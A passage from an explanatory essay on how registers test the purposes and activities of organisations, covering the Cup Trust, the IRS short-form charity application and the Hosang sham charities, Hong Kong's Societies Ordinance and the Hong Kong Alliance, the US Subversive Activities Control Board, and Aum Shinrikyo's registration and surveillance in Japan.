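Parliament had meanwhile passed the Charities (Protection and Social Investment) Act 2016, which lets the Charity Commission disqualify people and companies from acting as charity trustees. Mountstar was among the first cases, and the Commission barred the company and its three directors for the maximum of 15 years, according to its *Update on Cup Trust Inquiry* (2017). The power filled a gap, since the directors owed their duties to Mountstar and not to the charity, and Mountstar was under foreign law. But it applies to people who have already done damage. Margaret Hodge wanted something broader when the committee published its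 findings. She said in a notice on the UK Parliament website that if the trust really was a charity, the Commission should look into how the law ought to change. In 2019 the Commission still said it could not refuse a qualifying applicant over worries about its management.

The Commission changed its procedures. In guidance from 2011, it told staff to treat complex structures and links to commercial interests as high-risk. In February 2013 it brought back a process for following up concerns noted at registration, and in the next six months it referred 27 of about 3,000 applications for monitoring. It also searched the accounts of charities with incomes above £500,000 for the Cup Trust's features: little charitable spending, high fundraising costs and a foreign corporate trustee. It found 13 charities to look into and concluded that there was probably no other case like the Cup Trust. This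 search was an activities test run across a whole register with modest effort, but it depended on charities reporting their figures honestly, as the Cup Trust more or less had.

### The American short form

The Charity Commission had the Cup Trust's deed, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask most new charities for their founding documents. In July 2014 it introduced Form 1023-EZ, a short application for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3), the part of the tax code that covers charities. Organisations can use the form if they have assets of up to $250,000 and expect annual receipts of up to $50,000. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, led by the National Taxpayer Advocate, independently represents taxpayers within the IRS. Its *A Problem of the IRS's Own Making* reports that the IRS approved about 15,000 of these forms between August and December 2014 and more than 49,000 in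 2017, when they made up 65% of all applications for this status.

Applicants attest that they meet the legal requirements and, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) explains, need not send their articles of incorporation or by-laws. One requirement is the "organizational test", under which the articles must contain a purpose clause that limits the organisation to exempt purposes, and must ensure that its remaining assets go to such purposes if it dissolves. This is a purposes test in the sense used earlier, except that the applicant judges whether it passes. When the IRS finds a faulty document, it asks the organisation to amend it and accepts a statement, signed under penalties of perjury, that the organisation has done so. The Taxpayer Advocate Service said it was "perplexed" that the IRS would not check.

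### What the approved articles said

The Advocate's researchers tested the form by checking successful applicants' articles of incorporation, which the IRS had not read, for the two required clauses. They used a representative sample of corporations in 20 states that post the articles online for free.

Of the 408 organisations in the 2015 study, 37% failed the test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Oops, IRS Wrongly Gave Tax-Exempt Status to Many EZ Filers* (2016). About 30% had no acceptable purpose clause and 23% had no adequate dissolution clause, so many lacked both. The failure rate was 26% in the 2016 study. In 2017 it was 42% in a sample of 337 (the law firm Wagenmaker Law gives the sample size). It rose to 46% when the researchers added four more states that had begun to publish articles. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's 2019 study of erroneous Form 1023-EZ approvals found that 159 of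 347 organisations failed, again 46%.

These studies measured defective documents, not fraud. A neighbourhood food bank whose founder left out the dissolution clause would fail, while a swindler who copied the approved wording would pass. A reviewer would have found little to object to in the Cup Trust's stated purposes. The samples also left out unincorporated groups and most states, so the rates may not hold for every organisation that uses the form.

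Some of the defects still mattered. One organisation's articles had no purpose clause and provided that its assets would go to a named individual if it dissolved. Its donors would have had little protection, even if the founder was honest.

The IRS's own figures support this. It approved only 77% of the applications for which it first requested documents or basic information, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Recognition as a Tax-Exempt Organization*. Almost 20% of the applicants did not qualify in law, although all had attested that they did. In 2018 the IRS added a box in which applicants describe their mission or main activities in at most 255 characters. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that this did not appear to prevent wrong approvals, since the failure rate was higher in 2019 than in 2017. This is unsurprising, because a description of activities would hardly make up for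 a clause missing from an organisation's articles.

The IRS has replied that an organisation's status depends on how it operates. The Taxpayer Advocate Service agreed that operations matter but said an organisation must first pass the organisational test. The IRS is right that good wording proves little about conduct. Its argument would be stronger if the short application form examined conduct, but the form asks for little more than a 255-character description of the applicant's mission or activities.

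Later filings are supposed to supply some of the missing information. A charity that normally receives no more than $50,000 a year need only send an electronic postcard annually, and it automatically loses its tax exemption if it files nothing for three years. By May 2018, about a third of the organisations approved on the short form in 2014 had lost their exemption this way. Many had probably closed or forgotten to file. The rule removes inactive organisations, but a fraudster can keep the exemption by sending the postcard.

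### Seventy-six charities at one mailbox

In 2020 a group called the American Cancer Society of Michigan applied to the IRS from a rented mailbox on Staten Island, New York. The IRS approved the application even though the real American Cancer Society, which had no connection with the group, had already warned it that the man behind the group was running a fraud. The New York Times' *IRS failed to catch nonprofit tax fraud* (2022) counted 76 non-profits that the IRS had approved for the same man, Ian Hosang, who had pleaded guilty to federal fraud and money-laundering charges in 1999. Others had names such as the United Way of Ohio, after another well-known charity.

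A Brooklyn grand jury indicted Hosang in May 2022 for grand larceny, identity theft and a scheme to defraud. The Brooklyn District Attorney's *Man Indicted for Stealing over $150,000 by Soliciting Donations* (2022) alleges that he formed 23 fraudulent charities, took at least $152,000 and spent it on his mortgage, credit cards and liquor. It also alleges that he listed a Brooklyn resident as the director of many of the charities without her consent. Hosang pleaded not guilty, but he told the *Times* that he had done "very wrong". He also pointed out that the IRS had approved all his charities.

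That approval helped bring in donations. The *Times* reported that they arrived through online platforms that let people choose among IRS-approved charities, so Hosang hardly had to promote his groups. People who would never have sent a cheque to a mailbox on Staten Island could reasonably take the listing as a sign that somebody had checked the groups.

The short form made this easier, but it was not the only cause. Hosang switched to it in 2019 and got 56 of his approvals in two years. The other 20 or so came through the older process, in which the IRS receives the documents. Between 2014 and 2018 the IRS approved 17 of his groups with "American Cancer Society" in their names. Former IRS officials told the *Times* that tax law does not forbid sound-alike names and that nobody systematically checks applicants for a history of fraud. Reading the articles would not have exposed him if the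 clauses were in order, but comparing the applications would have, because dozens of them gave the same mailbox, the same kind of trace the two London company agents had left.

The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, reports that the IRS once denied as many as one application in 53, but only one in 2,400 under the new system.

### What the IRS has changed since

The *Times* story led Bill Pascrell, who chaired the House of Representatives subcommittee that oversees the IRS, to demand answers from the agency (Accounting Today, *IRS grilled over fake charity fraud schemes*). The IRS has since focused on detection. Its plans for 2026, as summarised by the accountancy firm EY (2026), include network analysis and AI tools to find inappropriate relationships among exempt organisations, and a language model to help with referrals. Network analysis should be able to connect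 76 charities to one mailbox. In April the IRS (2026) also asked whistleblowers for information about exempt organisations and others that misuse federal funds. Neither measure by itself ensures that a reviewer sees an applicant's articles.

Audits of existing organisations have also increased. Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) calls the rise between the 2024 and 2025 financial years extraordinary. With more audits, officials test activities more often, but they also have more discretion. Accounting Today's *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* reports that the IRS and the Treasury have threatened the exemptions of non-profits whose policies do not align with the administration's. This discretion is a greater threat to an honest charity with unpopular views than a form that checks its clauses.

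The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, warned in its review of Form 1023-EZ that too little information could let "unscrupulous individuals" use the exemption for illegal activities. Its latest report on the division responsible, *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), came out on 19 August 2026 and covers the financial years 2021 to 2025. It compiles statistics on the division's work rather than checking whether approved applicants qualified.

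### Speed and scrutiny

One argument for the short form is that it is faster. In 2012, before the short form was introduced, an application that needed a reviewer waited nine months to be assigned to one, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Overextended IRS Resources and IRS Errors in the Automatic Revocation and Reinstatement* (2012). For a parents' group hoping to raise a few thousand dollars, such a wait could outlast the project. The short form removes most of the wait because, the Advocate found, the IRS approves these applications "almost automatically". The IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that reviewing organising documents would lengthen processing and undo the form's efficiencies, and that requiring them would rule out electronic filing. The IRS also says the form saves applicants trouble and saves the agency money.

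The Advocate proposed a compromise in which applicants would submit their articles unless their state already published them free online, where the IRS could look them up. If reading two clauses took fifteen minutes, checking the 49,000 forms approved in 2017 would have taken roughly 12,000 hours, or a year's work for six or seven full-time staff. The correspondence would have taken longer. If 42% of applicants nationwide had faulty articles, the IRS would have had to write to some 20,000 of them that year, mostly small groups that had made a mistake. Many could have fixed it by adding a standard paragraph, but all 20,000 applications would have been delayed.

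That work would produce better documents and give assets some protection when a charity closes. It would do little against someone like Hosang. Comparing addresses and responding to the American Cancer Society's warning would have taken less work and been more effective against him. Those checks need not delay anyone else. Britain's fast track could likewise have taken eight days over an ordinary village charity and longer over one whose only trustee was a company in the British Virgin Islands.

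## Registers meant to expose disguised societies in Hong Kong and the United States

Charity registrars in Britain and the United States mostly took applicants at their word. Hong Kong and the United States have also tried to use registers to expose groups with reasons to hide. Hong Kong wanted to find triads (Chinese secret societies, many involved in organised crime) and political groups with foreign ties, while the United States was looking for communist organisations and the fronts they controlled.

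### What a Hong Kong society had to declare

Hong Kong required all societies to register from 1911 to 1920, and many kept registering voluntarily afterwards. The Societies Ordinance of 1949 made registration compulsory again. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background information on the Societies Ordinance* (2003), the attorney general argued that a record of all societies and their purposes would help maintain law and order. He also wanted the power to refuse to register societies with foreign political links, because of political unrest around the world at the time. He planned to make the Commissioner of Police the Registrar of Societies.

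The 1988 text of the Hong Kong government's *Societies Ordinance* defined a society as any club, company, partnership or association, whatever its objects, apart from a list of exceptions. A new society had 14 days to apply to the Registrar. Under the *Societies Rules* (1961), three of its office-bearers or sponsors signed a form that stated its objects, its meeting places, and the names, addresses and occupations of its office-bearers. They attached its constitution, which had to set out its objects and the purposes for which it could spend money. The Registrar could exempt a society from registration if it was established solely for religious, charitable, social or recreational purposes.

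The Registrar could refuse a society because of its connections as well as its objects. The grounds included links to a society that had lost its registration, an office-bearer whose criminal record made him unfit, a connection with a political organisation abroad, and political influence over a school. He could also refuse a society if he was satisfied that people would probably use it in ways that harmed "peace, welfare or good order". He had to refuse a name that he thought would mislead the public about the society's character or purpose. American tax law had no rule requiring the refusal of misleading names when Ian Hosang registered his sound-alike cancer charities.

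From 1961 the Registrar could also order a society to stop any activities that appeared to him not to match its objects. If it disobeyed, he could give it 14 days to show why he should not cancel its registration. The society could not amend its constitution to fit its activities without his approval. To find out what it was doing, he could demand a list of its members, the addresses of its premises and a count of its meetings over the previous six months. Anyone who supplied false information risked a fine of HK$10,000.

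These checks were of little use against a triad that never applied. The ordinance therefore made triads unlawful whether they registered or not, and it treated any society that used triad rituals or titles as a triad. Any other society that failed to apply also became unlawful after 14 days, and its office-bearers risked five years in prison. Prosecutors still had to find an undeclared group, but they could then punish the people who ran it without proving its purpose.

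A Triad Renunciation Tribunal, added in 1988, took evidence from triad members. Those who wanted to leave had to make a sworn declaration naming their triad and describing their recruitment, rank and initiation. No triad would have filed this information about itself, though the tribunal's proceedings were confidential.

Some rules were hard on lawful societies. From 1982 the Registrar could move to cancel a society's registration if more than 10% of its members, or more than ten members, whichever was fewer, had been convicted of any crime within a year. In a sports club with 2,000 members, eleven convicted members would have been enough, even if their crimes had nothing to do with the club. A society could appeal only to the Governor in Council, the colonial governor advised by his Executive Council.

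### Refused as a society, registered as a company

The Hong Kong government's *Societies Ordinance* (1950) had a loophole from the start, because it excluded companies registered under the Companies Ordinance. If the Registrar of Societies refused a group, the same people could form a company with the same objects and apply to a different registrar.

The Hong Kong government closed this route in July 1959 with the *Companies (Prevention of Evasion of the Societies Ordinance) Ordinance, 1959*. One section let the Registrar of Companies hold up a new application and refer it to the Governor in Council if he suspected that the founders were trying to get round a refusal, cancellation or dissolution under the Societies Ordinance. The Governor in Council could then order him to refuse the application.

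Another section let the Governor in Council order the Registrar of Companies to strike off a company already on the register if, as a registered society, it would have been liable to lose its registration. The company ceased to exist once a notice appeared in the government gazette, though its directors and members kept their liabilities. The Official Receiver, the government's insolvency official, took over its property, paid its debts and gave any surplus to those entitled to it under the company's constitution.

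The law was temporary at first, and the Hong Kong Legislative Council extended it for a year from January 1960. In 1970 the government repealed the section the council had used to extend it. In 1984 the provisions moved into the main companies law, the Hong Kong government's *Companies Ordinance* (1984), as section 360B, on new applications, and section 360C, on existing companies.

Section 360B could stop a refused group only if the Registrar of Companies connected its new papers with the old refusal, which was easy if the founders used their own names and difficult if they used nominees. Section 360C exposed every company in Hong Kong to the same grounds as a society, including companies that had never been refused or hidden anything.

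### How the grounds changed

After adopting a Bill of Rights in 1991, Hong Kong amended its Societies Ordinance in 1992 to replace registration with simple notification. In 1997 China's legislature declined to keep the main amendments after the handover, and Hong Kong brought registration back. The table follows the comparison in the Hong Kong Legislative Council paper.

| | Before July 1992 | July 1992 to June 1997 | From July 1997 |
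|---|---|---|---|
| New society | Applies within 14 days | Notifies the police within a month | Applies within a month |
| Main security ground | Purposes prejudicial to peace, welfare or good order | Threat to Hong Kong's security, public safety or public order | National security, public safety, public order or the rights of others |
| Foreign political link | A ground in itself | Not a ground in itself | A ground if the society is a political body |
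| Order to stop activities outside the objects | Yes | No | No |
| Section 360C applies if a society could lose its registration | Yes | No | Yes |
| Section 360C applies if a society could be banned | No | Yes | Yes |

The Secretary for Security told legislators in 1992 that "security" meant the survival or well-being of the whole territory, not the interests of the government. The 1997 law instead used "national security", which it defined as safeguarding the territorial integrity and independence of the People's Republic of China. The legislator Bruce Liu said the definition lacked certainty. Officials told his committee that the police would receive guidelines limiting the term to what was necessary in a democratic society. In July 1997, after the law had passed, they decided against guidelines, saying that societies varied too much and that the police would have time to consult the Secretary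 for Security.

The 1992 reform removed the power to stop activities outside a society's objects, and the 1997 law did not restore it. Using that power had required comparing what a society did with what it had declared. The remaining grounds for acting against a society mostly concern how dangerous it is, so a society can be banned even if it is honest about its aims. In September 2018, for example, the Secretary for Security banned the Hong Kong National Party under section 8 of the ordinance for advocating independence, the party's publicly stated aim.

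### Striking off the Hong Kong Alliance

The Hong Kong Alliance in Support of Patriotic Democratic Movements of China organised the city's annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It was a company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits, and had been on the companies register since 15 June 1989, according to Webb-site's *Entities dissolved in HK in 2021*. In September 2021 its members voted to close it and appointed two liquidators. The government struck it off the register on 26 October, before the liquidators had finished.

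The Hong Kong government's *Chief Executive in Council orders Registrar of Companies to strike Alliance off* explains the decision. The Chief Executive in Council, the successor to the Governor in Council, considered a recommendation from the Commissioner of Police, the views of the Secretary for Security, and representations from the Alliance and one of its directors. One of the five goals the Alliance had always promoted was "ending one-party dictatorship". The Chief Executive in Council took this to mean ending the Communist Party's leadership, and concluded that working towards it amounted to seeking to overthrow China's basic system. Section 360C applied because the Secretary for Security could have banned the Alliance under section 8 if it had been a society.

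Hong Kong had passed the original law to catch groups that hid from one register by joining another. In its statement, the government relied on a goal that the Alliance had publicised for decades. It did not accuse the Alliance of hiding its purpose or of becoming a company to avoid being refused registration. The government applied this purposes test 32 years after the Alliance incorporated, under a security law that was little more than a year old.

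The government called the order a necessary and proportionate restriction on freedom of association and expression. The security law's offence of subversion requires force, the threat of force or "other unlawful means", and the statement described no force or threat by the Alliance. Richard Tsoi, one of the liquidators, called the order "premature and unnecessary", according to Business Standard's *Hong Kong Alliance hits back at Lam for striking group*. The Alliance was already closing, so the order had little to prevent, but it did take control of the dissolution away from the liquidators.

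### The demand for information

The police used a separate power to find out whether the Alliance had foreign backing. Rules made under the 2020 National Security Law let the Commissioner of Police demand information from a "foreign agent", broadly someone who acts for a foreign government or political organisation and is directed or paid by it. On 25 August 2021 he served notices on the Alliance's office-bearers asking for records, some going back to 1989. They refused, and denied in an open letter that they were anyone's agents. They also invoked their rights to privacy, freedom of association and protection against self-incrimination, according to *HKSAR v Tang Ngok Kwan* (2025), a law-report summary from Bernacchi Chambers, the chambers of two of the defendants' barristers.

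A magistrate convicted Chow Hang-tung, Tang Ngok-kwan and Tsui Hon-kwong of failing to comply. Each received four and a half months in prison in 2023, according to the public broadcaster RTHK (2025). The magistrate had required the prosecution to prove only that the Commissioner reasonably believed the Alliance was a foreign agent. A High Court judge agreed and barred the defendants from challenging the notices in a criminal trial.

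The Court of Final Appeal unanimously overturned the convictions on 6 March 2025. Its *Press Summary* (2025) explains that the prosecution had to prove that the Alliance was in fact a foreign agent, because the rules referred to foreign agents rather than to people whom the police believed to be foreign agents. The rules also gave the police another way to get information from people who were not foreign agents. The defendants could dispute the notice's validity at trial because a valid notice was an essential part of the offence.

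The prosecution used an investigation report and the recommendation to serve the notices as evidence that the Alliance was a foreign agent. Both concluded that there were reasonable grounds for thinking so, but the magistrate had let the prosecution black out all the assessments behind that conclusion. The court called this "self-defeating" because it removed the only material the prosecution relied on. The redactions also made a fair trial impossible, since the defendants could not answer a case they were not allowed to read.

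The judges did accept that the police could demand documents older than the security law if they reasonably believed the documents were necessary to prevent or investigate a security offence. According to the official notice *DoJ studying court judgment* (2025), the government responded that it would study the judgment to see how it could improve enforcement.

The appeal did not concern the striking-off, which the Chief Executive in Council could order without proving anything in a criminal court. On much the same suspicion, the government could dissolve the Alliance because of what it openly said, but the conviction could not stand because it depended on secret control that the government had not proved. After more than three years of litigation, the case had produced no public evidence that the Alliance was a foreign agent. Hong Kong has since passed a broader law, the Safeguarding National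 Security Ordinance, which took effect on 23 March 2024.

### What made an American organisation a front

Hong Kong borrowed part of its test for foreign links from American law. In 1997, officials defining a "connection" with a foreign political organisation consulted a section of the American criminal code. Under that section, an organisation is subject to foreign control if it takes money from a foreign government or party, or lets one determine its policies. The section comes from the Voorhis Act of 1940, which required certain political organisations under foreign control to register. To avoid registering, the Communist Party of the United States left the Communist International, the Moscow-led association of communist parties, in November 1940.

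The Internal Security Act of 1950 made this kind of escape harder. It set up a five-member Subversive Activities Control Board, which could decide after a hearing that an organisation had to register, whatever the organisation called itself. The Act distinguished two main kinds of organisation:

- A "Communist-action organization" was substantially directed, dominated or controlled by the foreign power behind the world communist movement, and operated primarily to advance that movement's objectives. Congress had the Communist Party in mind.
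- A "Communist-front organization" was substantially directed, dominated or controlled by a Communist-action organisation, and operated primarily to support it, a communist foreign government or the world movement.

The second definition required proof of both control and purpose. A peace group that communists had joined was not a front unless they also controlled it, and a group that they controlled was not a front unless it mainly served the communist cause. In deciding whether it did, the Board had to consider

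1. how far the people who ran the group, with or without a title, were also active in running a communist organisation or government;
2. how far its money and other support came from such bodies;
3. how far it used its funds, resources and staff to promote their objectives;
4. how far its positions on policy failed to deviate from theirs.

This test was more thorough than Hong Kong's because it required the Board to look beyond the list of officers and trace money in both directions. Company and charity registers often lack that evidence. But the fourth factor was weak evidence of control, because people can reach the same opinion independently and a front could occasionally disagree with the Party to look independent.

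President Truman made this objection when he vetoed the bill in September 1950. He warned that a group campaigning for cheap housing out of sincere concern might count as a front because communists exploited the same issue. He also thought the scheme would not work, and compared it to "requiring thieves to register with the sheriff". Congress overrode the veto the next day.

### The order against the Communist Party

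An organisation that the Board found to be a front had to register with the Attorney General and file its officers' names and addresses and an account of its income and spending. A Communist-action organisation also had to list its members. An organisation that defied a final order faced a fine of up to $10,000, and its responsible officers also faced up to five years in prison. Each day of delay was a separate offence.

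The Attorney General petitioned for an order against the Communist Party in November 1950. The Board heard witnesses, many of them former members, for more than a year, and in 1953 ordered the Party to register. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 1956 because nobody had resolved the Party's allegation that three of the government's witnesses were perjurers. The final ruling, *Communist Party v Subversive Activities Control Board*, came in June 1961, more than ten years after the petition.

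The Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter's majority opinion accepted that the Party could be under Soviet control even if Moscow had no formal means of enforcing obedience. The Party could cite *NAACP v Alabama* (1958), in which the Court had refused to let Alabama demand the membership lists of a civil-rights group whose members faced reprisals. Frankfurter replied that Congress had found a much greater danger, a foreign-directed movement that used secrecy to win support from people who would have refused it had they known the truth. He concluded that the First Amendment's protection of speech and association did not stop Congress from ending this secrecy. Justice Black, in dissent, thought that the Act in effect outlawed a political party.

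The majority declined to decide whether registration would violate the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. It considered the question premature because nobody had yet refused to sign a form on that ground and had the government reject the claim.

### Registering as something unlawful

When the Party did not register, the Board ordered individual members to do so, as the Act provided. The question the Court had postponed came before it again in *Albertson v Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965).

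Refusing to sign the form was a crime, but a member who signed it admitted belonging to the Communist Party. The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to belong to an organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, if the member knew and shared its aims. Signing therefore admitted one of the things prosecutors had to prove. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a party official, Junius Scales, under that law in 1961, on the same day that it ruled on the Party's registration.

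Congress had foreseen the difficulty, and the Act barred prosecutors from using the fact of registration as evidence against the person who registered. But it did not stop them from using the form as a lead, for example by looking for people who had attended meetings with the member. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this protection was too narrow and that the government could not compel members to register.

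The government relied on a 1927 ruling that a bootlegger still had to file a tax return. Justice Brennan distinguished it by looking at who had to answer. A tax return asks neutral questions of the whole public, whereas the Board's form went to a group that he described as "inherently suspect of criminal activities". This distinction matters for any register meant to expose wrongdoing. A state can ask every company who owns it, and a criminal who lies has committed a further offence. If it asks only suspected criminals to identify themselves as such, they can lawfully refuse to answer. (Ownership disclosure by AI developers, covered later, is a question of the first kind.)

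An organisation has no right against self-incrimination in American law, so the government also prosecuted the Party itself. But someone had to sign its registration form, and signing meant admitting to being an officer or member. A jury convicted the Party in 1962 and the court fined it $120,000. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned that conviction in 1963 because the government had not shown that anyone was willing to sign. Prosecutors won a second conviction, and the same court overturned it in 1967.

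Neither the Party nor any of the groups that the Board had found to be fronts ever registered as ordered. In January 1968 Congress abolished the duty to register and let the Board publish its own findings instead. The Board closed in 1973.

### What the hearings proved and what they cost

The Board did establish some facts about control. It gathered extensive testimony and documents on the Communist Party's loyalty to Moscow, and the courts accepted its conclusion, but that loyalty had never been much of a secret. More revealing evidence came from Morris and Jack Childs, brothers in the Party who secretly worked for the FBI. From the late 1950s they delivered millions of dollars in secret Soviet subsidies to the Party. The FBI kept the operation secret to protect them, so this evidence could not be used in a public hearing. Hong Kong's prosecutors faced a similar choice when they blacked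 out their reports on the Alliance. Evidence of hidden control often comes from informants, and a state that will not reveal it may be unable to prove its case.

The Board had more trouble with alleged fronts, whose relations with the Party changed over time. In 1965 the Supreme Court set aside the Board's orders against the American Committee for Protection of Foreign Born, which helped immigrants facing deportation, and the Veterans of the Abraham Lincoln Brigade, who had fought in the Spanish Civil War. The Court found the evidence too old to justify ruling on the constitutional questions. A group can change its leaders and funding within a year, so findings about who controls it need regular updating, but the Board's procedure took several years.

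These delays harmed members of lawful groups. A final order against a front barred its members from federal jobs and from applying for passports, ended the group's tax exemption and required it to label its publications as coming from a communist organisation. The Supreme Court struck down the passport ban in 1964. Even before an order became final, a group had to pay lawyers and might lose donors who did not want their names in its accounts. The penalties applied whether or not the group or its members had committed a crime, and someone who had joined to help immigrants could be penalised because of what the Board found about the group's leaders.

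## Aum Shinrikyo, a registered religion with hidden companies

The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its registration as a religious corporation was accurate but incomplete. The group had a founder, a doctrine, monks and thousands of sincere believers, but it also had a hidden weapons programme, which it supplied through companies with ordinary registered purposes.

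### Recognition in 1989

Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga school in 1984. From 1986 he required committed followers to leave secular life and give the group everything they owned. He renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, and in 1989 applied to the Tokyo metropolitan government to make it a religious corporation.

The Religious Corporations Act of 1951 required an applicant to submit evidence that it was a religious organisation, along with rules stating its purposes, officers, property arrangements and any businesses. The Act defined a religious organisation as a body that mainly spreads teachings, holds ceremonies and trains believers. Officials had to check that the rules complied with the law and that the applicant met this definition, which meant testing its purposes and looking briefly at its activities. If it passed, they had to certify it.

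Tokyo officials hesitated to certify Aum as a religious corporation because families had complained about how it treated its members. Aum's followers protested at government offices, and Tokyo certified the group in August 1989. The test under the Religious Corporations Act was whether a group was religious. Aum had a good case that it was, and the complaints did not bear on that question.

Certification gave Aum legal personality and tax advantages, and allowed it to own land and buildings and run businesses to support its religious aims. It also gave Aum some protection from officials, because the Act was a reaction to Japan's suppression of religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s. Officials could revoke a certificate within a year if the body turned out not to be religious, and a court could dissolve a corporation that seriously harmed the public. But officials had no general power to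 demand accounts from a corporation they had doubts about, or to question it.

### Companies with ordinary purposes

Aum's followers ran computer shops, restaurants and a publishing business that brought in money. They also ran trading companies that bought equipment and materials for the weapons programme. Aum took over an engineering firm whose owner had become a believer. Some of these companies were working businesses with premises and staff.

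Japanese companies, unlike most new British ones, must state their objects. That made little difference in Aum's case, because a trading company that buys industrial goods is doing what its objects describe. Many of the goods were dual-use, with both permitted and forbidden uses, and a supplier who checked the customer's registration would have found a plausible buyer.

The registration papers did not connect the companies to Aum. A follower who owned shares in his own name could truthfully list himself as the owner. To find the connection, an official would have needed to compare the companies' directors with a list of Aum's members, which Aum did not have to file.

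Much of what outsiders know about the programme came from members after their arrest. For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed members and particularly credited the help of Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had worked on the weapons and whom Japan executed in 2018. The study's publisher, the think tank Center for a New American Security, said it filled a gap because the weapons work and earlier attacks were less well known than the subway attack. Testimony from convicted members calls for caution, but they could explain what a purchase was for, which could not be learned from invoices or company registers.

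### The warnings and who held them

Several public bodies held evidence against Aum before March 1995.

| Date | Warning sign | Main holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families' complaints about Aum | Tokyo metropolitan government |
| November 1989 | Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, vanishes with his wife and baby son; an Aum badge is found in their home | Kanagawa police |
| 1990 | Suspected breaches of land law when Aum bought a site in a village | Kumamoto police |
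| June 1994 | A sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto kills seven people, and an eighth victim dies years later | Nagano police |
| July 1994 | Residents near Aum's compound in Yamanashi complain of fumes | Yamanashi police |
| November 1994 | Soil from near the compound contains a residue linked to sarin | National police scientists |
| February 1995 | Kidnappers seize the brother of a follower who had left Aum | Tokyo police |

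Japan's police forces are organised by prefecture, and the National Police Agency coordinated them without running their investigations. Kanagawa police treated the Sakamoto case largely as a disappearance, although Aum members had murdered the family. In Matsumoto, Nagano police concentrated on a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was a victim. Yet judges hearing a land dispute involving Aum lived near where the attackers released the gas.

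The police forces were also wary of appearing to persecute a religion. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until after the subway attack. The Tokyo officials who handled Aum's registration could not investigate crimes. The Public Security Intelligence Agency, a branch of the Justice Ministry that monitors subversive groups, had mostly focused on political extremists.

Before November 1994, police forces in different places had suspicions about separate crimes, and pooling them might not have produced any stronger evidence. The soil result gave them physical evidence linking Aum's compound to the weapon used in Matsumoto, about four months before the subway attack. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on 1 January 1995. Aum responded by destroying material and disguising its production building as a place of worship, which convinced a visiting scholar of religion.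 Tokyo police eventually planned large raids for 22 March. Aum attacked the subway two days earlier, hoping to disrupt the investigation.

In 1996 Japan changed its police law so that prefectural forces could more easily pursue organised crime across their boundaries. It was still trying to bring intelligence together thirty years later, when a new National Intelligence Bureau, which collates information from the police, the defence ministry and other bodies, first met on 31 July 2026. In Hürriyet Daily News' *New intelligence body meets in 'spy paradise' Japan* (2026), a Tokyo professor describes the previous arrangements as "disjointed".

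### Dissolution and the 1995 amendment

Tokyo's governor and chief prosecutor asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve Aum in June 1995, and the court agreed that October. It found that Aum had departed from its purpose as a religious organisation and endangered the public by setting up a sarin plant. The court had very strong evidence for this activities test, but applied it only after the attacks. The Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1996. It regarded the effect on believers' worship as indirect, because dissolution took away Aum's legal personality and tax advantages but did not forbid anyone to practise its religion.

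The Tokyo District Court destroyed its records of the case, including the original decision, in March 2006, according to *Tokyo court disposed of records linked to AUM cult dissolution order*, a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute. Historians and later courts therefore lost the main file on one of the few cases in which a Japanese court had dissolved a religious corporation.

In December 1995, the Japanese parliament amended the Religious Corporations Act. The education ministry took over from governors the oversight of corporations active in more than one prefecture. All religious corporations had to submit lists of officers and property every year, and many also had to submit accounts. After consulting an advisory council, officials who suspected grounds for dissolution could demand reports and ask questions, but they could enter a corporation's premises only with its consent.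 The amendment thus gave officials regular information about a corporation's people and money, in addition to its stated purpose.

The ministry first used the questioning power in November 2022, to investigate the Unification Church, whose fundraising had come under scrutiny after the former prime minister Shinzo Abe was assassinated. The church refused to answer some questions, and in March 2024 a court fined its representative 100,000 yen (Jiji Press' *Dissolution hearings may be prolonged* (2024)). The fine was small for a large organisation, but officials had other evidence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the church's dissolution because of the harm caused by how it solicited donations. The court again called any effect on worship indirect and found that no other remedy would work (Jiji Press' *Dissolution order for former Unification Church becomes final* (2026)).

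The amendment came too late for Aum. The court's dissolution of the corporation had removed the organisation from the only register that might have kept track of it, and its believers carried on as an unincorporated group with no annual filings to make.

### Surveillance under the 1999 law

The Public Security Intelligence Agency first tried to have the remaining group banned under a 1952 law against subversive organisations. The independent Public Security Examination Commission refused in 1997 because it was not satisfied that the group posed enough of a future danger. In 1999 parliament passed a law that permits surveillance, without a ban, of organisations that have committed indiscriminate mass murder.

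The agency applies for surveillance, and the Commission decides after considering the evidence and the group's response. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Agency requests ninth renewal of Aum surveillance* (2026) sets out the conditions for an order. Members must have committed mass murder as part of the group's activities, and at least one further ground must apply, such as the ringleader's continuing influence or a doctrine that encourages killing. The Commission must also find it necessary to keep track of the group's activities. An order lasts up to three years. The Commission made the first order against Aum in January 2000 and has renewed it eight times.

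A group under surveillance must report its officers, members, land, buildings and assets every three months. Agency officers can enter and inspect its premises, and anyone who refuses or obstructs them commits an offence. Surveillance goes much further than registration because officials can compare the reports with what they find and do not need the group's consent to enter.

The order covers an organisation, under any name, that Matsumoto founded and led to spread and realise Aum's doctrine, and whose members follow that doctrine. Aum took the name Aleph in 2000. A faction led by Fumihiro Joyu left in 2007 and became Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), and another group later formed around Misako Yamada. The Commission treats all three as continuing the original organisation, so changing its name did not end the duty to report.

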